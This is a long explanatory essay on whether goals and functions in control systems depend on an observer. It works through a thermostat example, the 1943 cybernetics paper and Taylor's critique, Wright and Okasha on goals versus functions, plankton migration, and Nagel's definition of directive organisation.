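# Goals and functions in control systems, and whether either depends on an observer

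## The thermostat and the question about the observer

A control system senses a variable, compares it with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference. Everyday examples include a room thermostat with its heater, the cruise control in a car and the float valve in a toilet tank. Living bodies contain similar systems. The engineering textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) gives the example of the liver and pancreas, which together hold a person's blood glucose at about 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres.

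People often describe control systems in terms of purpose. They say that a thermostat has the goal of holding the room at 20 °C and the function of keeping the people in the house comfortable. But a thermostat has no wishes, and philosophers and systems theorists disagree about what makes such statements true. They also disagree about whether having a function differs in kind from having a goal, and whether a thermostat would have either if nobody described, designed or used it.

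### One cold night

A simple on-off thermostat controls the heater in a single room. It contains a temperature sensor, a switch for the heater and a dial, which someone has turned to 20 °C. This value is the set point, the reference that the thermostat compares with the sensed temperature. When the sensor reads below 19.5 °C, the switch closes and the heater runs. When it reads above 20.5 °C, the switch opens and the heater stops. Between those thresholds, the switch stays as it was.

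Engineers call this gap between the thresholds hysteresis. Åström and Murray explain that it solves two problems with the rule "full heat when too cold, no heat when too warm". The rule does not specify what to do when the error is exactly zero, and a noisy sensor near a single threshold would make the switch jitter. The gap also means that the present temperature alone does not determine what the thermostat does. At 20.2 °C, the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last.

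Some round numbers, chosen for illustration, show the loop at work. Suppose the room loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the air outdoors, at 0.1 degrees per hour for each degree of difference, and suppose the heater by itself would warm the room by 4.5 degrees per hour. Then

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 4.5\,s - 0.1\,(T - T_{\text{out}})$$

where $T$ is the room temperature, $T_{\text{out}}$ the outdoor temperature, and $s$ is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off.

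On a mild evening, when it is 5 °C outdoors, a room near 20 °C loses about 1.5 degrees an hour with the heater off, so it takes 40 minutes to cool from 20.5 to 19.5. The sensor reading then passes the lower threshold and the switch closes, turning the heater on. The room now gains 3 degrees an hour and reaches 20.5 after 20 minutes, when the switch opens again, so the heater runs for a third of the time.

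During the night the outdoor temperature drops to −5 °C, and the room now loses 2.5 degrees an hour with the heater off. It cools from the upper threshold to the lower in 24 minutes and needs 30 minutes to climb back, so the heater runs for 30 minutes out of every 54. The room temperature swings between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, as it did in the evening. The thermostat has no outdoor sensor or forecast, so the cold affects it only through the temperature of the room.

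The drop in outdoor temperature is a disturbance, an influence that would move the controlled variable if the system did not compensate. Suppose a timer replaces the thermostat and runs the heater for 20 minutes in every hour. On the mild evening it does as well as the thermostat, and the room averages 20 °C, but on the cold night the average falls to about 10 °C. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* makes the same comparison for a car with a desired speed of 65 mph. A 1% uphill grade slows the car by 5 mph if the throttle is fixed in advance, but by only about 0.05 mph if a controller uses the speedometer reading.

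The thermostat has negative feedback, which the timer lacks, meaning that a deviation from the reference causes action that shrinks the deviation. If the same thermostat were rewired to switch the heater on above 20.5 °C and off below 19.5 °C, the feedback would be positive. With 5 °C outdoors, a room that crossed the upper threshold would then climb towards 50 °C, and one that crossed the lower would cool to the outdoor temperature. The counterpart in the chapter *The Engineering of Purpose* is a toilet tank that fills itself when it already holds too much water. Both versions of the thermostat have the same sensor, switch and heater and differ only in the sign of the feedback, so no single component accounts for the steady temperature. The room's temperature and the heater govern each other, which is why Åström and Murray warn that one has to analyse a feedback system as a whole.

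Control also has limits. In the example, once the outdoor air falls to about −25 °C, the room loses heat as fast as the heater can supply it, and in deeper cold the room cools even though the heater runs constantly. The sensor also measures the temperature only where it hangs. A thermostat near a roaring fireplace can read 68 °F while someone in the study shivers. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* includes this case as a warning about where to put sensors.

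### Why anyone took the matter up

Such devices are far older than the theory of them. In the third century BC Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, built a water clock with a vessel that held its water at a constant level to keep the flow steady. *The Engineering of Purpose* lists his device as the first on record. Around 1620 Cornelis Drebbel made an incubator for hens' eggs in which alcohol expanded as it warmed and lowered a damper over the fire. Windmill builders were already working on governors with spinning balls when James Watt's workshop adapted the idea to the steam engine around 1788. The philosophical interest came with the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of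 Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, meaning action that narrows the gap between a present state and an intended one. In 1943 he and Bigelow, with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, published a paper that applied this analysis to machines, animals and people. Engineers already knew governors and thermostats well, but this generalisation was new.

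Biologists had their own reason to be interested, since they can hardly describe a heart without mentioning that its function is to pump blood. Before Darwin, the best explanation of such fitness for purpose was that a benevolent Creator had designed living things. Natural selection explained adaptation without a designer, but left it unclear what biologists now meant by purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists the suspicions about purpose talk that the biologist Ernst Mayr collected: that it brings in a special life force, makes future outcomes cause present events, conflicts with mechanistic explanation, and attributes minds to things that have none. A thermostat seems to raise none of these problems. Its switch closes because the sensor registers 19.4 °C now, not because the room will reach 20.5 °C in half an hour. If this counts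 as having a goal, then at least some goals are compatible with ordinary mechanism. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh, drawing on the cybernetic work, coined "teleonomic" for adapted, goal-directed systems, so that biologists could describe them without committing themselves to Aristotle's final causes.

### Two statements about one device

The statements "its goal is 20 degrees" and "its function is to keep the house comfortable" are checked in different ways, though they sound alike. We can check the first by opening a window and watching whether the heater runs longer and the temperature comes back, or by turning the dial to 18 and seeing whether the room follows. These tests concern how this device behaves now and would reveal nothing about comfort. To check the second statement, we would ask the owner or the manufacturer, or find out why people put thermostats in houses.

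People had a hand in the thermostat's goal, since somebody turned the dial to 20. And if Darwin was right, nobody designed or installed the heart, yet it seems to have a function. Some theories hold that an item's function comes from a history of selection, and others that it comes from what the item contributes to a larger system. Neither kind requires that anyone intended anything. It may still turn out that the goal belongs to the device and the function to the people around it, but it is too early to conclude that from the thermostat. The regulation of blood glucose complicates both parts of that conclusion, since it has neither a dial nor an owner who installed it.

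### What "depends on an observer" can mean

Much of the dispute is about the claim that goals or functions depend on an observer, but people mean several quite different things by that claim.

Money illustrates one kind of dependence on an observer. A five-dollar bill is money only because people accept it as money. The philosopher John Searle, who begins from this example in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), calls such features "observer-relative". His observers include a thing's makers, designers, owners, buyers and sellers, as well as people who merely look at it. He also uses the example of a screwdriver. Its mass and chemical composition don't depend on what anyone thinks, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it for that purpose, use it that way or regard it as one. As a rough test, he suggests asking whether the feature could exist if there had never been any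 sentient beings. People's attitudes are an exception, because they couldn't exist without sentient beings but are still real features of the people who have them. This report calls a thing attitude-dependent if it exists only because someone intends, uses, values or regards something in a certain way.

An attitude-dependent fact is still a fact. Searle insists that it is not just his opinion that the paper in his pocket is money, and someone who denied it would be mistaken. So if the thermostat's function is attitude-dependent, it does not follow that a passer-by can give it a new function by declaring one, or that all claims about its function are equally good.

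Velocity is relative to a frame of reference. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h, her speed is 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. There is no further fact about how fast she is really going. Physicists often call the frame an "observer", but a frame doesn't need anyone in it. Rocks were moving relative to each other long before there were any observers. Velocity therefore passes Searle's test, even though a statement of velocity is incomplete until someone specifies the frame.

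A claim about a control system is description-dependent if it is true only relative to a choice of variables, system boundary or time scale. For example, a room with a thermostat is often just warming or just cooling over ten minutes, but over a week it stays at about 20 °C. A boundary around the unit on the wall contains only a switch that opens and closes with the air temperature. The loop appears when the boundary also includes the heater and the room. Anyone who thinks that the thermostat has a goal therefore has to explain which description reveals it, and why that description should count for more than the others. This could be a serious difficulty, but it differs from the one about money, because choosing a boundary or a time scale does not determine what is true under it, and the room's weekly average is about 20 °C regardless of anyone's attitude.

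An observer may also be needed only to find something out. Astronomers need telescopes, a theory of gravity and a unit of measurement to state the mass of a planet circling a distant star, but the planet would have that mass even if there were no astronomers. Searle makes the same point about what he calls brute facts, such as the fact that hydrogen atoms have one electron. Stating such a fact requires language, but the fact is distinct from the statement. Similarly, somebody has to open the window and read the thermometer to learn that the room returns to 20 °C.

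This last kind of dependence applies to everything anyone has ever found out, so it is harmless and cannot show that goals and functions have a special tie to observers that planets lack. It causes trouble only when people rely on it in an argument without noticing. For example, people must interpret a thermostat's behaviour to tell that it has a goal, but it does not follow that the goal lies in the interpretation. Astronomers infer a planet's mass by interpreting the light that reaches them, and nobody concludes that the mass lies in the interpretation. To show that the thermostat's goal depends on an observer in a way that matters, one has to argue for attitude-dependence or description-dependence, which need different tests. The test for attitude-dependence is whether the goal would remain if the device and its behaviour stayed the same but nobody intended or thought anything about it.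 The test for description-dependence is whether the goal changes when the boundary or time scale is changed and people's attitudes stay the same.

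## How goals and functions come apart

It matters whether having a goal and having a function are the same thing, because if they were, any conclusion about whether one depends on an observer would also hold for the other. Philosophers who wrote about purpose in the middle of the twentieth century collected several cases where one applies and the other doesn't, which is the usual way to show that two concepts differ. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha calls the distinction a commonplace of that period.

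### Functions without goals

In *Functions* (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright began by distinguishing what goal-directedness and functions apply to. Goal-directedness is a property of behaviour. Calling a homing missile goal-directed means that it turns when its target turns. But things that don't behave can still have functions, as a chair does in holding up a sitter and a windpipe does in carrying air.

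In *Changing ideologies*, an interview recorded in 1997, Ernst Mayr makes a similar distinction in living things, between processes that move towards a goal and features that are simply well adapted. He counts the heart and the eye as adapted features because they involve "no movement" and no endpoint. This is an odd description of the heart, since it moves when it beats. In Okasha's more careful version of Mayr's view, the circulation of the blood is a goal-directed process and the heart is the organ that carries it out. Okasha's own example, a stag's antlers, avoids the problem, because we can sensibly ask what antlers are for but not what their goal is.

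The thermostat contains a part of this kind. In many older models, the sensor is a bimetallic strip, made of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts as they warm. The strip bends as the temperature changes, which opens or closes the heater's switch. Its function is to work the switch at the right temperatures. Unlike a chair, the strip does something, but on a workbench it only bends with the temperature. If someone holds a match near it, it bends further, and nothing in the strip counteracts the change. So the strip has a function in the thermostat but no goal of its own.

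Wright also held that some behaviour has a function without a goal, such as pacing the floor or blinking. Pacing may relieve tension, but the person isn't trying to get anywhere. A blink wets the eye, although people don't usually blink in order to wet it. These examples are less certain than the chair, because they depend on what counts as a goal. If a goal requires wanting something, an ordinary blink has none. But if people blink more in dry air and so keep their eyes moist, blinking starts to resemble the heating system. Theorists disagree about reflexes for this reason. Okasha reports that the philosopher Ernest Nagel thought the knee jerk was clearly not goal-directed. Nagel used it as an objection to Mayr, who held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint. This dispute doesn't affect the example of antlers, which have no goal.

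### Plankton in the light

Wright gives an example of a behaviour whose goal differs from its function. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink over the course of a day. According to Wright, the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the animals roughly constant, and experiments with artificial light can establish this. For instance, one could brighten the water with a lamp and see whether the animals sink until the light around them is as dim as before. Wright took the function to be maintaining a constant supply of oxygen, which normally varies with the sunlight. The lamp experiment would provide no evidence about this function.

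The biology in this example needs correcting. Okasha agrees that light is the main cue for the movement, but he thinks oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit and names predator avoidance as the leading hypothesis. The review *Light pollution of freshwater ecosystems* (2023) gives the same explanation. Many zooplankton (animal plankton) stay in deep, dim water by day to reduce the risk from fish that hunt by sight, and come up at night to feed. Other explanations have not been ruled out, and *Revealing Evolutionarily Optimal Strategies in Self-Reproducing Systems via a New Computational Approach* (2019) mentions saving energy in colder, deeper water and avoiding solar radiation.

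"Constant light" is also too strong a description of the goal, at least for the marine animals that biologists have tracked. Häfker, Connan-McGinty and colleagues (2022), in *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche*, followed zooplankton with echosounders in an Arctic fjord around the spring equinox and calculated how much light reached them. Over a day, the light varied by a factor of about a million both at the surface and at a fixed depth of 120 metres. At the animals' average depth it still varied by a factor of about ten thousand, so migration reduced the variation about a hundredfold.

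Häfker and colleagues think light probably sets an upper limit for the animals rather than a particular depth to aim for. *A marine zooplankton community vertically structured by light* (2021) reports a soft limit of this kind across days, seasons and years, with most of the animals below it. If Wright's plankton are similar, their goal is to keep the light below a certain level. They would then be like a frost thermostat, which stops a room from falling below 5 °C and does nothing at higher temperatures. Even this goal would not account for every daily migration. In *Diel Vertical Migration in Deep Sea Plankton* (2013), van Haren and Compton recorded migrations in the Atlantic that continued below 650 metres, where sunlight has less than a ten-millionth of its strength near the surface.

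With these corrections, Wright's example still shows that a goal and a function can be different outcomes. The goal is now dim water, and the function is to avoid being eaten.

### Okasha's causal chain

Wright said that the function of a behaviour may be either a natural accompaniment of its goal or a consequence of it. Okasha accepts the case of the accompaniment but objects to the case of the consequence. Suppose that a behaviour $b$ causes the goal state $g$, which in turn causes a benefit $c$:

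$$b \rightarrow g \rightarrow c$$

If $c$ improves the animal's chances of surviving and reproducing, then so does $g$, because $g$ brings about $c$. So we have as much reason to call $g$ the function of the behaviour as we do $c$. Okasha adds that convention partly determines which effect in a long causal chain we call "the" function, and probably also which we call "the" goal. In a chain like this we can therefore always choose $g$ for both, so that the goal and the function coincide.

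This reasoning does not apply when the benefit merely accompanies the goal. Suppose the plankton actually benefit by saving energy in cold water. Sinking takes them to water that is both dim and cold, but the dimness doesn't make the water cold. Plankton that found a dim, warm place near the surface would reach their goal and save no energy. Dimness guides the behaviour but contributes nothing to the benefit, so reaching dim water isn't the function.

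If the fish hunt by sight, dim water protects the plankton because it is dim. Häfker and colleagues suggest that the upper limit on light may reflect the level at which such predators can hunt efficiently. Okasha instead treats avoidance of predators as another accompaniment of low light, and so as support for Wright. But if the dimness itself protects the plankton, then sinking brings them into dim water, which keeps them safe, and this is the kind of causal chain to which Okasha's objection applies. Staying in dim water would then be one of the functions of the migration as well as its goal. An experimenter could investigate this by shading shallow water and checking whether fish catch fewer plankton there.

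But even then Wright would have a good reply, because the argument shows that the goal $g$ is also a function, not that the further benefit $c$ is also a goal. To test whether $c$ is a goal, we would have to separate it from $g$. In a tank without fish, dim water makes the plankton no safer. If they still sink when the lamp gets brighter, they are regulating the light, even though the behaviour evolved because it kept them safe from fish.

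According to *Size-structured risk assessments govern Daphnia migration* (2008), the freshwater plankton *Daphnia* swim towards visible light and stay in surface waters unless ultraviolet radiation or predators threaten them. This suggests that their behaviour depends on danger as well as light. An experiment that varied only the light would not reveal the effect of danger, and could lead someone to describe their goal too narrowly.

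The heating system is also a chain, in which switching the heater on and off keeps the room at 20 °C and the warm room keeps people comfortable. We can apply Okasha's reasoning about natural selection to what the owners want. They want the room at 20 °C because it makes them comfortable, so holding that temperature and providing comfort are both functions of the system. But it doesn't follow that comfort is one of its goals, because whether anyone is comfortable makes no difference to what the system does. The thermostat near the fireplace leaves the heater off however much the person in the study shivers. And if the family goes on holiday without turning down the dial, the system keeps the empty house at 20 °C.

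### Parts and wholes

Goals and functions also tend to belong to different things. Okasha points out that we can usually restate the goal of an organism's behaviour as a goal of the organism. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, then that is also the swallow's goal in flying south. We often can't do the same with functions. The windpipe's function is to carry air, but that is not the animal's function.

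Okasha limits the point to behaviour and excludes processes inside the body. For example, the goal of blood glucose regulation may be to keep the level steady, but that is not ordinarily a goal of the person, who may never have heard of glucose. So the restatement works for the swallow because the whole bird migrates, but it does not work for everything with a goal.

Functions can't always be restated as goals of the organism, partly because biologists assign functions to individual traits, and a trait doesn't have to benefit the organism that has it. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, males with a certain variant of the X chromosome produce no sperm that carry a Y chromosome, because genes on the X disrupt their formation, so these males have far fewer viable sperm than normal males. According to Okasha, this trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome rather than the fly.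 Biologists can therefore explain what the trait is for, but they can't restate its function as a goal of the fly.

Okasha uses this example while discussing the metaphor of an organism as an agent trying to survive and reproduce, which biologists use. The metaphor works only if most of the organism's traits contribute to that single end, a condition he calls "unity of purpose". Biologists can assign a function to a single trait without this unity.

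In the heating system, the strip, the switch and the dial each have a function, but none of them has the goal of holding the room at 20 °C. Even the whole thermostat lacks that goal without the heater and the room, because they complete the loop. People who say that the thermostat has this goal are using the name of one part for the whole system. As with the swallow, the goal that running the heater serves can be restated as the system's goal, but the strip's function can't be restated this way because it is not the function of the heating system.

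The comparison with organisms fails in one respect. The heating system as a whole has the function of keeping people comfortable, but a wild swallow as a whole doesn't seem to have a function. A sheepdog does, because a shepherd keeps it to herd sheep. So it seems a whole system can have a function too if it has a role in something larger, such as a household or a farm.

### Four combinations

There may also be goals without functions, the reverse of the antlers, which have a function but no goal. A child who avoids stepping on the cracks in the pavement lengthens some strides and shortens others to miss them. Avoiding the cracks is the child's goal, but it need not serve any function. A thermostat that came together by chance in a scrapyard might be a mechanical example.

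In other cases, the goal and the function appear to be the same. Okasha gives the example of a bird's courtship dance. "The function of the dance is to attract mates" and "the goal of the dance is to attract mates" seem to him practically synonymous.

| Combination | Example | Goal | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | Bimetallic strip | None | To work the heater's switch |
| Goal only | Walking home without stepping on cracks | To miss every crack | None |
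| Both, and the same | A bird's courtship dance | To attract mates | To attract mates |
| Both, and different | Daily migration of plankton | Dim water | To avoid predators |
| Both, and different | Heating system | A room at 20 °C | To keep people comfortable |

Some of these entries are firmer than others. Attracting a mate leads to chicks, so someone could name the chicks as the dance's function. The dance's goal and function are the same only if we end the causal chain at attracting a mate. Someone might also say that children's games have the function of training coordination, which would give the walk home a function. The strip is a firmer example, and the antlers are firmer still.

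One secure example is enough to prove that "goal" and "function" express different concepts, but not that we could explain either without the other. Being an uncle is different from being a parent, yet the definition of an uncle mentions parents, since an uncle is a parent's brother. Functions may depend on goals in a similar way. The strip has no goal, but it may have its function because it helps the heating system reach the system's goal. According to the goal-contribution theory, all functions are of this kind. Antlers fit that theory if they contribute to a goal the stag does have. The fruit fly's missing sperm are more of a problem for the theory, because their absence reduces the fly's reproduction.

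Wright defined a thing's function, roughly, as the effect that explains why the thing is there, without referring to goals. Goals can in turn be defined through functions, so that a system's goal is the outcome its control mechanism has the function of producing. On that definition, a scrapyard thermostat would have no goal unless it had a function, however reliably it held its temperature. Anyone who finds that hard to accept needs an account of goals that does not rely on functions. The cybernetic writers of the 1940s believed they could give one by looking at how a system behaves.

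## Goals defined by how a system behaves

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, set out to study objects only through their inputs and outputs. An output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that changes the object. They ignored the object's materials and the arrangement of its parts so that they could describe a torpedo and a cat in the same terms. If they could define a goal this way, an object could have one without having a mind.

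"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) first defines behaviour broadly, as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and then narrows it in steps. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event, as when a torpedo hits a ship.

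Purposeful behaviour divides further according to whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake sees a frog before striking at it, but the strike is too quick for nerve impulses to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change it. In other cases, signals from the goal correct the behaviour continuously, which Rosenblueth and colleagues identified with negative feedback. They called this kind "teleological", an old word for "directed to an end", but did not mean that a later event causes an earlier one.

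"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" distinguishes pursuit that involves prediction from pursuit that does not. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone.

This way of describing behaviour led Rosenblueth and colleagues to propose that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, mainly controls the feedback in purposeful movement. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, turn back too hard and swing wider each time until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum have a similar problem when they lift a glass of water to drink. The hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

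### Clocks, guns and torpedoes

Rosenblueth and colleagues disagreed with people who held that all machines are purposeful. Their first counterexample was the roulette wheel, whose makers want its results to be random. A clock's makers have a purpose for it, but its hands move in an orderly way without moving towards any final condition. If someone pushes the minute hand forward by ten minutes, the clock stays ten minutes fast. People also use guns for definite purposes, but a gun works just as well when someone fires it at random.

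A target-seeking torpedo is different because it turns when the ship turns. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines "intrinsically purposeful". On their view, the clock and the gun have functions but no goals, like the bimetallic strip, while the torpedo's own behavior is directed at a goal.

If behaviour is purposeful whenever it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, then a boulder rolling downhill is purposeful, since someone could say that it is heading for the valley. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the phrase was vague, but replied that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects that purpose, and the right muscles contract without the person choosing each contraction.

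That reply may work for people, but not for a torpedo, which doesn't make decisions. For machines, the paper relies on its narrower definition, control by negative feedback. The behaviour is controlled by the error, which is the difference between the object's present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose". So even the more precise definition includes interpretation.

On a charitable reading, an observer guesses that the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship, and the guess is wrong if the ship turns and the torpedo carries straight on. The observer would then be needed only to find out what the goal is, as an astronomer is needed to find out a planet's mass. But the 1943 definition doesn't specify any such test, which left it open to criticism.

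### The exchange with Taylor

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that, on its definition of behaviour, a static object "behaves" if the things around it move, so a milestone would behave whenever a car passed. He also complained that the paper never defines "correlation". Ordinarily, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. On that reading the clock seems to have a goal, because its hands reach the top of the dial at noon and so are correlated in time with another event.

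These objections are mainly about wording, and a more careful definition could meet them. A more serious problem is circularity. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined negative feedback as control by the margin of error relative to a goal, so they can't use it to explain what a goal is. Taylor suggested avoiding the word "goal" by saying that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it indirectly and oppose whatever it is doing. But this description doesn't mention a particular outcome. The drag on a boat grows as the boat speeds up and opposes its motion, and nobody would say that the boat therefore has a goal. A non-circular definition has to mention a particular outcome without assuming that it is a goal.

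Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they imagine a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human driver or mechanical sensors and controls steer it. In both cases, the man can dodge and the car will turn to follow him.

They also argued that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), reports their example of a weapon that pursues targets its designers never intended. If it keeps adjusting its course until it hits them, it has a goal that nobody gave it on purpose. This is a good argument against equating a machine's goal with what its makers intended. It is less effective against someone who thinks that only creatures with minds have goals, since they can say that the weapon has no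 goal at all.

Taylor took roughly that position in his rejoinder. He granted that the reply had removed some of his difficulties, and gave his own account in terms of belief and desire. He doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He also noted that the idea was older than cybernetics, since the philosopher R. B. Perry had discussed nearly the same view in 1917, using the thermostat as one example.

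*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the dispute to the claim that talk of purpose is superfluous because ordinary causes already explain everything the cyberneticians described. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not dispute the causal explanation, since they held that teleological systems can be just as deterministic as any others. But it doesn't follow that talk of purpose is superfluous. A complete causal account of one cold night would trace each closing of the thermostat's switch to a sensor reading. It would not show that the room would also have returned to 20 °C if someone had opened a window or if the night had been milder. That is a further fact about the system, and the philosophers who took up the subject next tried to state it exactly.

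### Plasticity and persistence

Tugby traces two concepts used to define goals by how a system behaves, plasticity and persistence, to work by E. S. Russell, Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel between the 1940s and the 1960s. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances so that it still reaches the outcome or stays on course for it.

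Sommerhoff's example is a rat that has learned to run through a maze to a food box. If the experimenter floods the maze and puts the rat back at the entrance, it swims to the food. Swimming takes different movements from running, so the rat can't simply be repeating a chain of muscular responses. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, Sommerhoff concluded that psychologists who list an animal's "responses" are really listing its goals. In a related point, Braithwaite counted a change in the whole environment as a different starting point, and not only a change in the animal's position within it.

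The heated room is plastic in this sense. When it is 5 °C outdoors, a room that starts at 15 °C warms to the upper threshold in about an hour and three quarters, while one that starts at 25 °C cools for a little over three hours before the heater first comes on. In both cases, the temperature then swings between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. The system is also persistent, because the heater runs longer when the night turns cold.

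The room with a timer shows why we need both concepts. Its heater runs for 20 minutes in every hour regardless of the temperature, yet on a mild evening the room still recovers if someone lets it cool to 15 °C. A cool room loses less heat than a warm one, so the same heating gradually brings it back. It takes about 23 hours to come within half a degree of 20 °C on average, but it recovers from any starting temperature. The timer lacks persistence against the weather, so it failed on the cold night.

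Tugby points out that we can test for plasticity and persistence by changing a system's circumstances and watching what it does, without knowing the functions of its parts or much else about its inner workings. So this account would let us say that a thermostat assembled by chance in a scrapyard has a goal, and it lets a theorist explain functions through goals without arguing in a circle.

### Nagel's definition

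Nagel gave the most formal version. It is often called the system-property theory, because it makes having a goal a matter of the system's present organisation and behaviour. As Tugby presents it, the definition starts with a system $S$, its environment $E$ and a state $G$ that $S$ is in or could reach. $G$ is the candidate for the goal. We then list the parts of $S$ whose states affect whether $G$ holds. If there are three, we can write the state of the system at a given moment as

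$$(A_x,\; B_y,\; C_z)$$

where the capital letters stand for the parts and the subscripts for the states they are in.

Suppose the system is in $G$ and then part $A$ changes from $A_x$ to $A_{x'}$. Nagel calls this a primary variation if it would take the system out of $G$ so long as $B$ and $C$ stayed as they were. The system is "directively organised" towards $G$ if the other parts then change in a way that keeps it in $G$ or brings it back:

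$$
\begin{aligned}
(A_x,\; B_y,\; C_z) &\quad \text{in } G\\
(A_{x'},\; B_y,\; C_z) &\quad \text{not in } G\\
(A_{x'},\; B_{y'},\; C_{z'}) &\quad \text{in } G
\end{aligned}
$$

The change from the second line to the third is the compensating variation. The second line describes what would happen without it, and a system that compensates quickly may never leave $G$. We add a variable for the environment, $F_w$, so that variation can also come from outside the system.

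This avoids the circularity in the 1943 paper. We can propose any state as $G$ and check whether the system compensates, without first deciding that $G$ is a goal. But Nagel also required that $G$ be distinctive of the system and not an accidental feature of it, which is harder to check.

For the thermostat, let $S$ be the room with its heater and thermostat, $E$ the outdoor air, and $G$ an average room temperature of 20 °C. Three quantities inside the system matter: $h$, the rate at which the room loses heat per degree of difference from outdoors; $p$, the rate at which the heater warms the room while it runs; and $u$, the fraction of the time that it runs. The room averages 20 °C when the heat it gains equals the heat it loses:

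$$p\,u = h\,(20 - T_{\text{out}})$$

On the mild evening, $h$ is 0.1, $p$ is 4.5 and $T_{\text{out}}$ is 5, so $u$ has to be one third. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time from these values.

| Primary variation | Average room temperature if the heater still ran a third of the time | Share of the time the heater runs once the thermostat responds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens a window and $h$ doubles to 0.2 | 12.5 °C | Two thirds |
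| The heater weakens and $p$ falls to 3 | 15 °C | One half |
| The outdoor temperature falls to −5 °C | 10 °C | Five ninths |

In each case the change would take the room out of $G$, but a change in $u$ prevents this, so the heating system meets the definition for these variations. If the switch sticks closed, however, $u$ becomes 1, neither the walls nor the heater's strength changes to compensate, and the room warms towards 50 °C. It therefore seems best to apply the definition one variable at a time, and say that the system compensates for changes in $h$, $p$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ but not for a stuck switch.

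Compensation also has a limited range, which Nagel included in the definition. The heater can run anywhere from none to all of the time, so with the window closed the system can compensate for outdoor temperatures from −25 to 20 °C. With the window open, the lower limit rises to −2.5 °C, and on a night at −5 °C the room only reaches 17.5 °C.

Living bodies often have several parts that can compensate for a change. Nagel's example was the amount of water in the blood. If the blood had taken in more or less water, the kidneys, muscles and skin would have adjusted their activity. He concluded that biologists who describe such a system as having a goal are only emphasising the end of the process instead of the conditions that produce it, and that a description of its mechanism could convey the same information.

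### The pendulum and the ball

A hanging pendulum pushed aside swings in smaller and smaller arcs until it comes to rest at its lowest point. A ball pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. Both return to the same state from many starting points, as the room with the timer does, yet most people would not say that a pendulum has the goal of hanging straight down.

Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the state variables be independent, or "orthogonal". This means that the state of one part at a given moment must not determine the states of the others at that moment. In the pendulum, the relevant quantities are its displacement and the force that restores it. For a bob of mass $m$ hanging at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, the restoring force along its path is

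$$F = -mg\sin\theta$$

where $g$ is the strength of gravity. Once we have the angle, the laws of motion give us the force, so there aren't two separate things of which one could compensate for the other. Tugby contrasts this with Nagel's example of Watt's governor, whose spinning arms control the steam supply to an engine. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, the arms can turn at any speed whatever the engine is doing. The thermostat passes the test in the same way. With the wire to the heater cut, the heater may be on or off at any room temperature.

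Whether a system meets the requirement depends on which variables we choose. Physicists usually describe a pendulum by its position and velocity, which are independent because a bob at a given angle can be moving at any speed. When a push moves the bob aside, its velocity changes until the bob is back at rest at the lowest point. With these variables, the pendulum seems to satisfy the whole definition.

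Nagel could reply that position and velocity are both states of one part, the bob, whereas his definition is about different parts. The philosopher Justin Garson, whom Tugby cites, similarly contrasts a ball, which is the same all the way through, with typical goal-directed systems, which have distinct parts that make different contributions.

But a weight hanging from a spring also has distinct parts and returns to its resting place after a push. If we unhook the weight, it can be at any height whatever the length of the spring, just as the disconnected governor can turn at any speed. So the weight and spring pass the same test as the governor. A stricter test could require the parts to be independent while connected. That would exclude the spring, because the height of the attached weight determines the spring's length. But it would also seem to exclude the toilet tank, where a rigid link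 makes the water level determine how far the valve opens. A defender of the stricter test could choose different variables for the tank, such as the size of a leak and the opening of the valve. Whether the tank has a goal would then depend on the choice of variables, and we would need a reason to prefer that choice.

Some later theorists required negative feedback instead. Tugby thinks this clearly excludes the pendulum and the ball. He also thinks it probably goes together with independence, since he finds it hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables aren't independent. The toilet tank may be such a system. The feedback requirement also needs an account of what counts as a sensor, because the length of the spring varies with the position of the weight, much as the bend of the bimetallic strip varies with the temperature.

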